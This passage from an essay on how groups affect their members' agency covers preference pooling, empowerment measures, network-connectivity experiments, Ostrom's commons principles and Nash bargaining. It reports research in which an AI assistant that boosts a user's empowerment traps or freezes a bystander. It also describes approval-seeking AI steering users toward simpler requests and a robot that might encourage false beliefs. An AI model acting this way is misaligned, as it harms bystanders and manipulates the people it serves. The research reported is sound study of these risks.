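| Logarithmic pool | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | −0.20 | −0.20 |

With equal weights, the pool multiplies the friends' probabilities for each outcome and takes the square root. This gives 0.899 for the restaurant and √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01 for each of the others. Dividing by their total of 0.919 gives the percentages in the last row. Both friends do better in the pool than when they decide alone, because each friend's dislike of the other's second choice makes that outcome much less likely and the restaurant more likely.

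Choosing one friend at random to decide makes both of them worse off than deciding alone. Lee and colleagues prove that this method, which amounts to averaging the members' probabilities, can never make one member better off without making another worse off. One reason is that the averaged distribution is more spread out than the members' own, so unwelcome outcomes become more likely. In a logarithmic pool, by contrast, a member can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero.

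The mutual gain comes mainly from making both friends more consistent, which each could have done alone. If the first friend always went to the restaurant, the friend's welfare would be log 0.899 = −0.11, which is better than the pool provides. The friend chooses the concert a tenth of the time even though it is always worse than the restaurant by the friend's own measure. A person who goes to both restaurants and concerts for variety wouldn't see the added consistency as an improvement.

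In another way, the model's standard is too demanding. It compares membership with complete control, since "alone" means that the agent's own distribution settles the outcome. Two people who want the same cake both count as losing when they share it fairly, even though neither could have been sure of getting all of it otherwise. The model also can't describe someone who dreads an outcome they expect, because it treats expecting and wanting as the same thing. When Lee and colleagues let welfare differ from probability, they do find pairs of agents that both gain when there are two outcomes. But each agent in their construction, left alone, nearly always brings about the outcome it likes less.

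Lee and colleagues prove that an agent made of parts can gain from joining a larger group while one of its parts loses. Suppose the first friend is a pool of two equal parts, a music lover who would choose the concert 69% of the time and another part that nearly always chooses the restaurant. The music lover's expected welfare is −0.62 if it decides alone, −1.10 if the first friend decides, and −1.24 if the two friends decide together. Deciding together benefits the first friend but leaves the music lover even worse off. Similarly, a trade union can gain from joining a federation while some of the union's branches lose, so a deal that suits every organisation doesn't necessarily suit every person in them.

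Some sets of agents can't all gain from forming a group, whatever weights they use, and nobody gains by joining a collective agent that gives every outcome the same probability. But if a group does benefit all its members and its distribution then changes slightly, the members can adjust their own distributions so that everyone still gains.

Lee and colleagues also apply the model to attempts to make a language model friendlier. If developers give more weight to a friendly persona inside it, but the language model's overall behaviour has to stay almost the same, then either an unfriendly persona must gain weight or other friendly ones must lose some. Lee and colleagues caution that these personas are mathematical components and needn't correspond to anything identifiable in a real network.

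### What changes from one scale to the next

A theory that applies at every scale may omit the factors that matter most at each particular scale. One of Ngo's critics suggested that how far ahead an agent plans depends on how soon its rivals could destroy it. A company can make ten-year investments if nobody could bankrupt it within ten years. How widely agents cooperate might depend on which of them survive or die together, as the ants in a colony do. Even these rules wouldn't explain how millions of people came to build a country with a space programme, which the critic thought depended on how human minds extend their values from a few people to everyone.

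Ngo allows for some differences between scales. He expects that dividing an agent into smaller and smaller parts will eventually produce some that do only simple jobs, such as picking up a cup. Such a part looks only about a second ahead, so it hardly matters whether it is planning or following a habit. Unlike larger agents, it also doesn't need to form new concepts. A defender of scale-free theories could add that game theory is useful for both chess and war, even though it doesn't specify what the players want or how they came to want it.

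That defence is fair, but it limits what we can learn from the project about whether a particular group serves its members. Honeybee workers and committee voters both have a share in what their group does. A theory limited to what they have in common would leave out the rules that let committee members resign and the relatedness that helps explain why the bees eat one another's eggs.

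## How to measure the agency a member keeps

Harsanyi's weighted sum and Ngo's votes both evaluate a group by what its members want, which is reasonable as long as the group doesn't change what they want. Suppose a company's staff rate short hours at 8 and long hours at 3, and the company wants long hours. It could adopt short hours and get a satisfaction score of 8. Or it could train and flatter the staff until they rate long hours at 9, and score 9 with long hours. It would also meet the Pareto condition, because it would prefer what all its members had come to prefer.

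Cells joined by gap junctions are an extreme case, because they can't distinguish a neighbour's stress from their own. People usually have some idea of where a demand came from, but their wants can still shift without their noticing. In *Sour Grapes* (1983) the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call wants that shift to fit what is available adaptive preferences. Elster distinguished them from the wants of someone who deliberately learns to be content with less. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor for a long time may stop hoping for more, so they could report being satisfied in a survey despite their poverty.

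A group can shape a preference without making it suspect. A child who hated practising the violin may be glad at twenty that somebody insisted. Everyone's wants come partly from other people, so a measure that excluded all such wants would have almost nothing left to count. An alternative is to measure what members can do instead of what they want.

### Counting the states a member can reach

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this kind and called it empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity is an engineer's term for the most information that a line can carry. Here the "line" runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to the state that results:

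empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the later state. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If one button turns a light on and another turns it off, someone who can press either has 1 bit of empowerment over the light. If both buttons do the same thing, they have none.

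When every action has a certain result, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the resulting state, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the state beforehand. That uncertainty is greatest when the agent is equally likely to pick each state it can reach. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the number of reachable states adds one bit.

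Suppose a self-employed carpenter is thinking of joining a cooperative. Her "states" are the combinations of job and town she could be in. The cooperative's rota leaves her little choice at first, but its training and contacts give her more later.

| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 states (2 bits) | 8 states (3 bits) |
| In the cooperative | 2 states (1 bit) | 16 states (4 bits) |

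Joining halves her options over one year and doubles them over three. Whether she keeps her agency therefore depends on the time horizon, which the mathematics doesn't determine. If she may soon have to move to look after a parent, the one-year figure matters more to her, while a recruiter for the cooperative would quote the three-year figure. The three-year figure is less certain because it assumes that the cooperative won't change its rules in the meantime. It seems best to report both.

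### What the count leaves out

Counting options in bits ignores how much they matter, so a choice between 16 nearly identical desks scores 4 bits while a choice between prison and freedom scores 1. The count also depends on how finely the options are divided. The carpenter would gain a bit if her states also distinguished which of two van colours she chose. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) handles this with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control. This is sensible, but a group that chose the sensor for its members could leave out whatever it had taken from them.

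Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the options. *Empowerment* points out that the way of choosing actions that achieves the maximum is not how the agent actually behaves. Someone who never leaves town has the same score as an otherwise identical neighbour who travels every month. This is partly a strength, since a person can be free to leave without leaving. But a state counts in full even if only one exact sequence of steps leads to it, and people forget steps, get tired and make mistakes.

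A third fault, which matters most in groups, is that one member's score can be high partly because other members have few options. A manager who can send twenty people anywhere can reach many states partly because those twenty can reach few. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (Albarracin, de Jager and Hyland, 2025) distinguishes power that comes from relying on others to carry out one's wishes, which it links to exploitation, from power that comes from delegating tasks and so being able to work out more. The manager's score could rise by the same amount with either kind of power.

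### When helping one person traps another

In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner studied this problem in simulations. Two simulated people, a user and a bystander, move around a grid with walls and boxes that they can't shift. Each earns a reward for reaching a goal square, in some versions after touching a key. They aren't competing, because they can stand on the same goal and their rewards are independent. An AI assistant that doesn't know either person's goal learns by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment.

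The researchers tested the assistant in four grids. It could push and pull adjacent boxes in the first, only push them in the second, move any box from a distance in the third, and do that and freeze the bystander for four turns in the last. They trained it with four objectives, including estimates of empowerment and a count of reachable squares. The bystander lost empowerment under every combination of grid and objective. In the first grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box that then trapped the bystander in a hallway, and it left the box there, although stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. In the last grid, it froze the bystander more often as training went on.

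Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, including versions in which the two people had different goals. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway.

Another assistant, trained to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 versions and made no significant difference in the rest. This simple remedy worked better than the researchers had expected. But the user earned significantly less reward than with the original assistant, while the bystander earned more.

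The figure of 106 out of 110 is weak evidence of how often such harm would occur elsewhere, because all 110 versions have the same walls, boxes and starting positions. Yang and colleagues designed the layouts by hand and started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible. They also say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck. The experiments do show that an assistant can harm a bystander even when it has no hostile aim and the people's goals don't conflict. A committee that judges a new rule by how much it helps one department could harm other departments in the same way.

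### Adding up several people's power

Adding the two scores worked fairly well in the grids, but a sum of empowerment, like Harsanyi's sum of utilities, can sacrifice one member if others gain enough. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a different measure and a different way of combining it, as an objective for AI systems. Their measure of one person's power is

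W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where V(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they had that goal, and the sum covers all the goals they might have. If someone can reach any of k goals for certain, W is log₂ k, the same as empowerment. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. Someone who chooses between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, has a half chance of each of four goals. That gives 4 × ¼ = 1, or 0 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two certainties.

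This measure also accounts for human error. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. W is 0.7 bits with two options and rises to a maximum of about 1.5 bits with nine. With 100 options, the person picks the one they want only 9% of the time and W is −0.2, which is worse than having no choice. Empowerment would be 6.6 bits for the same 100 options.

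Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power by giving each person a penalty of 2^(−W), where W is that person's power in bits, and trying to keep the total low. Suppose two people each have 1 bit, so that each can choose between two goals. Each has a penalty of ½, and the total is 1. If one of them loses the choice, that person's penalty rises to 1, so the total exceeds 1 however powerful the other becomes. Heitzig and Potham say the rule protects a person's last binary choice.

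The protection holds only against the gains of one other person. If three people each have 1 bit, the penalties add up to 1.5. Taking away one person's choice and raising the other two to 3 bits each lowers the total to 1.25, so the rule favors the change. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses the penalty 2^(−ξW). Its theorem for larger groups shows that a person's last choice is safe from the gains of k others, each starting with 1 bit, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting it against a million others requires a ξ of about 20. A rule that strict would give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

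The evidence that the proposal works in practice is thin. In the 2025 experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because there was only one person, the experiment couldn't test the rule for combining people's power. Heitzig and Potham also warn that if people would reach more of their goals by holding false beliefs about what others will do, the robot might encourage those beliefs. A group that kept the peace by misleading its members about one another could score well for the same reason.

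### When a system changes what people ask for

Measures based on possible goals have one clear advantage over satisfaction, because a group can't raise them just by changing which goal a member has. This could matter in AI safety, where many researchers want AI systems to do what people intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, object that this aim treats people's intentions as fixed, when the systems can also change them. A system that earns approval by meeting people's requests can solve hard problems, or it can steer people toward requests that are simpler and easier to predict. If steering is easier, a system that aims only at approval will tend to do that. People would then get what they asked for, but the range of things they might ask for would shrink.

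Members might not notice that they have lost agency, because feeling in control is different from being in control. According to one leading theory, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares the prediction with sensory feedback. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the result. This comparison works well for detecting whether somebody else moved the person's arm, but it can't detect whether somebody else gave them the idea of moving it.

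Mitelut and colleagues argue that such optimisation necessarily causes this loss of agency. That seems too strong. A system with little influence over its users can't easily change their requests, and developers could judge a system by what users wanted before they started using it. But it does follow from the argument that approval is a bad measure of agency whenever the same system serves people's wants and shapes them. A firm that rewards its managers for results in staff surveys has a similar problem.

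Their alternative gives each of a person's future goals a value, based on how much it would contribute to the person's well-being and how achievable it is, and adds up the values. If an action lowers a goal's value, the formula multiplies the new value by a penalty factor. Suppose two goals are worth 10 each, and an action would change them to 16 and 6. The plain total rises from 20 to 22. With a penalty factor of ½, the 6 counts as 3 and the total falls to 19, so the gain no longer justifies the loss. The penalty is crude, however, because a trivial loss can lower the total almost as much as a serious one. If the second goal had slipped only from 10 to 9.9, it would have counted as 4.95.

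The formula also includes only goals that promote well-being, so somebody has to decide which goals do. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to take over more of the judging of effects on agency, because they think people do it badly. They may be right, but people who hand over that decision lose influence, and the formula would need to count that loss.

### Giving up options on purpose

People often have good reasons to close off options. A gambler may ask a casino to refuse him entry, and a couple who marry make promises to rule out things they could otherwise have done. A measure that treats every lost option as damage would count both as harms.

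Some of these losses lead to gains that make up for them. If ten members of the cooperative promise to turn up on Mondays, each loses a free day but gains nine reliable colleagues, so all ten may be able to reach more states over a year. Similarly, Heitzig and Potham's robot makes binding promises about its behaviour because people can plan better when they know what it will do. But a monk who takes a vow of poverty may have fewer options at every horizon, and it would be presumptuous to call his vow a mistake.

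A defender of empowerment can answer that it measures how much agency someone has, not how much they ought to have. The monk has less than he did, but he may still have chosen well. This seems right, so a low score alone is not grounds for complaint against the group. The complaint depends on whether the member knew what they were giving up, could have refused, and can still change their mind. Counting options at one moment can't establish the first two.

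### Options, influence, exit and endorsement

Counting options would show that the fox can't reach the grapes, whatever he thinks of them. It is less good at showing who controls the options. The residents of a comfortable company town might be able to choose among hundreds of jobs, houses and clubs, but have no say when the company decides to close half of them.

A measure of members' influence on group decisions would detect this. One such measure is empowerment applied to a vote. Somebody who decides a yes-or-no question alone has 1 bit of empowerment. If three people vote, and each of the other two is equally likely to go either way, the result matches a given member's vote 75% of the time, which gives that member 0.19 bits. With 101 voters, each member has less than 0.005 bits. These figures depend heavily on how the others vote. In the three-person case, the third member decides every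 vote if the other two always disagree with each other, and none if they always agree.

Adding up members' influence also works poorly, because the total favours dictatorship. Three voters have 0.57 bits between them, while a dictator and two subjects have 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham's measure favours the vote instead. It gives 0.17 bits to a voter who gets whichever result they want 75% of the time, and −1 to a subject who gets it half the time, whatever they do. Lower scores bring larger penalties, which add up to about 2.7 for the vote and 4.5 for the dictatorship. No measure of influence, though, captures much about a member who couldn't have prevented any decision but gets everything they want because they always agree with the majority.

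Apart from any bargaining power it gives, the ability to leave shows how much a member's options depend on the group. The 16 states the carpenter could reach in three years as a member may all depend on the cooperative's goodwill. Counting the states she could reach in three years if she left would test this. Before she joined, she could reach 8. If she has since sold her tools and lost her customers, she might reach only 2, so her agency outside the group would have fallen from 3 bits to 1 while her agency inside it rose. This count doesn't measure how the group treats people who stay, and it can be misleading about members who could easily leave but would have to abandon their friends or children.

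Endorsement on reflection means asking members whether they still accept the arrangement after learning how it came about and what else they could have had. It distinguishes the monk from the fox better than the other measures do, because the fox might change his mind if he could reach the grapes. It also allows for members who have given up options for good reasons. Like satisfaction, though, it can be shaped by the group, since a group that can change what its members want may also be able to change how they reflect. The soldier who has come to want to die for the regiment may endorse that wish however carefully he thinks about it. His views as a recruit wouldn't settle the matter either, because he knew nothing about the regiment then. Here, his options and his ability to leave are better evidence, because an observer can check both without relying on his judgement.

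## How tightly members must be joined for the group to do well

Experiments on problem-solving suggest that some groups find better solutions when their members have less contact, so members may not always have to give up independence for their group to do well. In other cases, the two may conflict. A carpenter who keeps her own tools and customers can easily leave her cooperative, but the cooperative might do worse if all its members kept a little apart.

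### How copying stops a search

Researchers often picture a problem as a landscape in which each position is a possible solution and its height represents how good that solution is. Someone who makes small changes and keeps only the improvements will climb the nearest hill and stop at the top, even if another hill is higher. A landscape with many hills is called rugged.

Suppose six people search a landscape with a low hill worth 50 and a high one worth 100, and each has a one-in-five chance of starting on the high hill. If they work alone, at least one reaches the higher top with probability 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, but most end up on the low hill and the average score is 60. If they compare results at the start and all join whoever is ahead, the average is still 60 when early scores don't reveal which hill is higher, because they all go to the high hill only 20% of the time. If they climb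 separately and then all join whoever is highest, they all reach the high hill 74% of the time and average about 87.

This example leaves out the main benefit of early copying, which is that slow climbers catch up. Real groups often gain from early copying at first.

### Groups that did better apart

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, asked 144 students to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each student had 72 trials, each combining three ingredients. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate lines, A and B. After the third ingredient in each line, students could progress further only by combining the two lines.

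The students worked in groups of six. In fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each trial. In partly connected groups, members worked in pairs for the first 36 trials, and then individuals made short visits to other pairs.

| | Found the third A ingredient | Found the third B ingredient | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 6 of 12 groups | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
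| Partly connected | 11 of 12 groups | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. But in almost 70% of cases, students adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed the same line. By then, the early ingredients of the other line scored so much lower that going back to try them wasn't worthwhile. On average, these groups produced their best remedy after only 35 trials.

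Derex and Boyd's task favours variety by design, because nobody can finish it without both lines. Copying was also effortless, whereas small isolated communities can lose skills that are hard to learn. Derex and Boyd therefore expect some intermediate amount of contact to work best outside the laboratory. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) reached the same conclusion about divided populations in *Divide and conquer*. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a possible example, the BaYaka hunter-gatherers, who live in separate camps with occasional exchange between them. They use 32 medicinal plants, although no individual in the study knew all of them.

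The timing of contact matters as well as the amount. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three 17 rounds to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. In some groups, members saw each other's latest routes every round. In others, they saw them every third round or never.

| Members saw one another's routes | Trials in which a member found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
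|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

The groups with occasional contact found the shortest route about as often as the groups with none (the difference was not statistically significant), and their routes were as good on average as those of groups in constant contact. Even the member with the best route so far improved most when they saw the others' routes after a period apart. A worse route can contain a stretch that belongs in the best one, and people who have worked separately have more of these stretches to share.

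People can also copy their own earlier solutions too much. When Bernstein and colleagues let participants reload their own best route with one click, participants tried fewer new routes, and all three kinds of group found the shortest route in 38–39% of trials.

Skilled people show the same pattern. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, gave 180 data scientists eight prediction problems, with two groups working on each. In one group, members could see the work of four neighbours. In the other, which was fully connected, they could see the best four solutions in the whole group. After the first round, the fully connected groups' average solution was 69% better. By the end, the less connected groups had found a better solution to all eight problems, and the best possible solution to four. However, the software returned anyone who tried a worse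 model to their previous one. This forced participants to improve their models in small steps, which is the behaviour that makes premature copying so harmful.

### Why close contact sometimes wins

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite. In 256 web experiments, groups of 16 people searched a desert map for hidden oil. Each player saw the results of three others, so no group was close to fully connected. Groups in which information took fewer steps to travel between members did better, even though the landscape was rugged.

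Derex and Boyd think the tasks explain the difference. A player searching for oil could jump to any point on the map, so one good guess was enough to leave a spot that was merely the best nearby. The students making remedies couldn't jump ahead, because later ingredients depended on earlier ones.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, offer another explanation, based on whom people copy. They simulated groups of 100 agents working on the same rugged problem in ten networks. In one version, each agent looked at three of its contacts and considered the highest-scoring solution among them. In another, it considered the most common solution among the three. In both versions, the agent adopted that solution only if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change to its own.

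Agents who copied the best did better in slower networks, while agents who copied the majority did better in faster ones. Copying the best already spreads a good solution quickly, so a fast network ends the search too soon. A new solution starts out rare, so it spreads slowly among agents who copy the majority. They search for longer and can benefit from a faster network. In every network, copying the majority led to better solutions than copying the best.

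Barkoczi and Galesic found the same reversal on the kind of landscape Mason and Watts used, so copying habits could explain the conflicting results even without the difference in tasks. The students quickly adopted successful ingredients, which looks like copying the best. But Barkoczi and Galesic don't know how Mason and Watts's players chose whom to copy. They only infer from the published results that the players followed something like the majority, so they haven't shown that copying habits are the actual explanation.

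People can also use their contacts to work out new solutions together. In the model in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), well-connected networks do better when members mostly collaborate in this way, while slower networks do better when members mostly copy one another. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* reports a similar benefit of collaboration in teams of up to 32 people mapping a crisis. Team members put in less effort than people working independently, but the largest teams outperformed an equal number of independent workers.

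A group can therefore adjust how closely it is joined in more than one way. For instance, some members can have more contact than others. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* describes an experiment with 1,620 people in seven kinds of network. In groups with a few central members, people learned from one another without all settling on the same answer, because those at the edge stayed relatively independent. This worked only where influence ran in both directions. The rules for sharing can also depend on what people already know. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) reports that such rules improved group performance in simulations by 37% over simpler methods.

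### Less contact is not the same as more agency

The members of the fully connected groups chose to copy because it raised their own scores, and the group lost variety as a result. These experiments therefore don't show that groups do better when their members are freer. Trying something new puts the person who does it at a disadvantage but helps everyone else, so people who can see everyone's work have a reason to leave the exploring to others.

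The experimenters prevented this by hiding information. A firm could do the same to its staff. They might then search more independently, but they would know less and have no say in what the firm hid. The staff could get the same benefit and keep control of the arrangement by agreeing not to compare drafts before Friday.

Controlling what people see can also change what they copy. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) points out that people who follow the majority respond to how common a view appears. Online recommendations can show them a marginal view so often that it looks like the majority view. People who follow the majority might therefore do well in an open network and still be easy for its operator to steer.

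### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

In these experiments, a member who copied a good solution took nothing away from the person who found it. On a shared pasture, by contrast, a herder who adds a cow gets all its milk, but all the herders share the damage to the grass. If they all add cows for this reason, they may ruin the pasture. Many economists concluded that only private ownership or government control could save it.

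The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed without either, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Ostrom compared such cases with others that had failed, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight design principles that the lasting institutions tended to share:

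| Principle | Effect on members' agency |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends | Constrains outsiders, and protects members from newcomers |
| Rules suit local conditions, and what people take matches what they put in | Constrains how much each member takes |
| Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Protects it |
| Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users | Constrains it, but gives members some control over the monitors |
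| Penalties start small and increase with the offence | Constrains it, but protects members from ruin after one mistake |
| Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Protects it |
| Governments respect the users' right to organise | Protects the group from the state |
| In larger systems, local groups belong to wider ones | Protects local control |

Groups that follow the principles limit members' use, have neighbours check on one another and fine people who break the rules, so the principles don't support leaving people alone. Honeybee workers also police one another, but unlike members of these groups, they can't meet to change the rules.

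The principles also don't guarantee that every member has a good life. The right to organise protects the group from outsiders but gives members no protection from the group itself. None of the eight requires that members be able to leave without losing their livelihood, and the principle about changing the rules covers only "most" of those affected. The economist Bina Agarwal found that community forestry groups in South Asia often left women out of decisions, although women gathered much of the firewood.

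In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás examined 91 studies that had tested the principles directly or indirectly. They concluded that the evidence supported the principles well, but proposed splitting three of them in two, for example by separating boundaries around the users from boundaries around the resource. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (2016), Baggio and colleagues compared 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry and found that the importance of some principles depended on the resource. Boundaries around the users mattered more when the resource moved, as fish do, and monitoring mattered more when it stayed in place. Rules that suited local conditions and a fair match between contributions and benefits seemed to matter everywhere.

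These reviews are encouraging, but case studies can't establish that the principles cause success. Researchers choose which communities to visit, and they judge success in different ways. Causation might also run the other way, since neighbours who already trust one another find it easier to hold meetings and keep fines small. Experiments that assigned rules to villages at random would be better evidence, but they couldn't easily reproduce an institution that has lasted five hundred years. The cases do show that people can restrain themselves for the good of a group while keeping a say in its rules, so in that respect at least they don't need to be joined as cells are.

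### The Law of the Stack

Ostrom's eighth principle leaves local matters to local groups. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) tries to prove the much more general claim that a system can adapt at its higher levels only if it leaves enough freedom at its lower ones. He calls this the Law of the Stack, where a stack is a series of levels, each built from the one below, as organs are built from cells.

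In Bennett's theory, a policy is a commitment that rules out some behaviour and leaves the rest open. Its "weakness" is the number of ways it can still be filled in, including adding nothing. Suppose a shop's staff can open early, bake bread and make deliveries, in any combination. If head office requires only that they open early, the policy has a weakness of four, because they can add bread, deliveries, both or neither. If head office requires all three, the weakness is one.

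Each remaining possibility becomes a basic term for describing behaviour at the next level up. With n terms, there are at most 2ⁿ combinations, so

weakness at the higher level ≤ 2^(weakness at the lower level)

Weakness at the higher level here means the weakness of the weakest policy that still does the higher level's job correctly. In the shop, the ceiling is 16 when only early opening is required and falls to 2 when all three activities are required.

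The proof assumes that each level has a finite set of terms, that the higher level gets all of its terms from the policy below, and that something outside the model, such as natural selection or a designer, has already settled what counts as correct. The model treats resources only indirectly, and Bennett says he would need to extend it to describe how they accumulate over time in an economy.

The result only sets an upper limit, so it is less useful than it sounds. If a lower level leaves 100 possibilities open, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, which an organisation is unlikely to reach. An organisation below the limit might adapt better by adopting a different lower-level policy that is no weaker. Bennett's statement that greater adaptability at the higher level requires a weaker policy at the lower level therefore doesn't follow in general. The count can also include several descriptions of the same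 behaviour. The shop's 16 combinations describe only five different conditions. For example, adding "opens early" to "opens early and bakes bread" changes nothing.

Bennett also uses the theory to explain how groups break apart. Each part has a set of policies it can follow, and the group can act as one only if at least one policy is in every set. Suppose two departments can meet on Monday or Tuesday and a third can meet on Tuesday or Wednesday, so all three can meet on Tuesday. If head office forbids Tuesday meetings, the first two can still meet on Monday, but the third can't join them. Bennett compares such splits to cancer, though he says this is purely an analogy.

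In this part of the model, a rule from above can only remove options, so it can never help the parts find a common policy, although real rules often do. For example, drivers who are willing to use either side of the road will crash unless they all choose the same one, so a law that forbids one side makes them safer. Bennett recognises that constraints can be too loose and sensibly recommends the weakest ones that still produce the behaviour the designer wants, but the theorem doesn't specify how weak they can be.

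More importantly, a member can be free to adapt without being free to have goals of its own. One of Bennett's examples is mission command, in which officers tell a unit what to achieve and let it work out how. Soldiers holding a bridge under such orders can adapt a great deal without having any say in whether to hold it. A liver cell also adjusts constantly to what the person has eaten. Bennett's measure could give the soldiers or the cell a high score for the many ways they can serve the whole, even if they can do nothing else. Empowerment has the same problem if it counts only the states a member can reach inside the group.

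Another of his examples is closer to the kind of agency at issue here. A government could give people the same amount of help either as food stamps or as a basic income. Food stamps let people choose what to eat, but a basic income also lets them pursue goals the government never considered.

### When everyone has to act at once

Loose joining works best where separate attempts take few resources and people can copy a success later. Inventors and scientists often work under these conditions. It can also suit work that divides into pieces with little effect on one another. Managing a shared resource requires somewhat tighter joining, but only where one person's use harms another. The herders in Törbel had to limit their cows, but the limit didn't restrict how they ran the rest of their farms.

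In some tasks, members can't usefully try different approaches separately. Heart muscle cells must contract in a precise order, which they coordinate by passing electric current through gap junctions. If they lose this coordination, the heart stops pumping blood and the person can die within minutes. Rowers in a racing boat also gain nothing from trying different rhythms. Bernstein and colleagues don't expect breaks in contact to help where exploring or learning is unnecessary or impossible. Groups that need a shared understanding of events may also benefit from close contact. *Collective minds* suggests that full connection may help people's memories and beliefs converge, while partial connection helps them build complex inventions.

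Members who must be tightly joined for one task needn't be in the rest of their lives. A rower has to pull in time with the crew for a few minutes, but can help choose the captain and leave the club at the end of the season. Mountaineers can each study a route alone and argue about it before they rope together. On a glacier, a climber who changes their mind can't safely untie, so their agency depends heavily on what they knew and could refuse before setting out.

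## What happens when a collective no longer needs its members

Someone who can't leave a group may still have some protection if the group would suffer without them. Climbers roped together on a glacier, for example, can't safely abandon one another because each depends on the rest.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can use exit, by leaving or taking their custom elsewhere, or voice, by complaining, voting or protesting to change things from inside. Exit can strengthen voice, since managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, but it can also weaken it. Hirschman described how Nigeria's railways stayed bad while trucks took their business. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. The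 lost fares didn't worry the managers much, because they could rely on public money.

Exit had little effect there because the railways could do without their customers. Voice can fail for the same reason. Staff who complain have some power if the firm would lose money when they stopped working, but if it could replace them within days, they have to rely on the manager's kindness or on the law.

### What each side could do alone

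In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to work out how two parties would divide what they make together, based on what each would have without an agreement. Suppose a member and a collective make 100 together. Apart, the member has 20 and the collective has 30, so they gain 50 by cooperating. If both want as much as possible, Nash's solution splits the gain equally, and the member gets 20 + 25 = 45.

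Now suppose the collective buys a machine that lets it make 70 without the member. Together they still make 100, and the member works as well as ever, but they now gain only 10 by cooperating. The member gets 20 + 5 = 25.

The member's share is always the average of two numbers:

member's share = ½ × (what the member has outside + what the member adds)

The member adds 100 minus what the collective can make without it. The first number measures how well the member is protected by being able to leave, and the second measures how well it is protected by the collective's dependence on it.

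| | Member has outside | Collective makes alone | Member adds | Member gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 30 | 70 | 45 |
| The collective buys the machine | 20 | 70 | 30 | 25 |
| The member also loses any living outside | 0 | 70 | 30 | 15 |
| No machine, but the collective punishes refusal | −60 | 30 | 70 | 5 |

Dependence protects people only if they can withhold what the group depends on, as the last row shows. The owners of Caribbean sugar plantations badly needed labour, but they punished refusal with violence, so the people they enslaved got almost nothing for their work.

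It also matters whether the group needs a particular member or only somebody like them. A body needs skin but can spare any one skin cell. Similarly, a firm that could replace any one of its ten workers, but not all ten, loses little when one leaves and a great deal when they all strike. The ability to strike together therefore gives the workers some protection, which they lose if a machine can do all ten jobs.

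New technology doesn't have to hurt the member. Its effect depends on whether it makes members more useful or unnecessary. If the machine also raised what the two could make together from 100 to 140, the member would again add 70 and get 45.

The example describes an indifferent collective, which gives the member only what bargaining requires. By contrast, families look after sick children who add nothing to the household's income, and many firms treat people better than they have to. But a member who depends on such goodwill has no protection if it ends.

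### Societies that could run without people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole societies, without using Nash's formula. They set it out in six steps:

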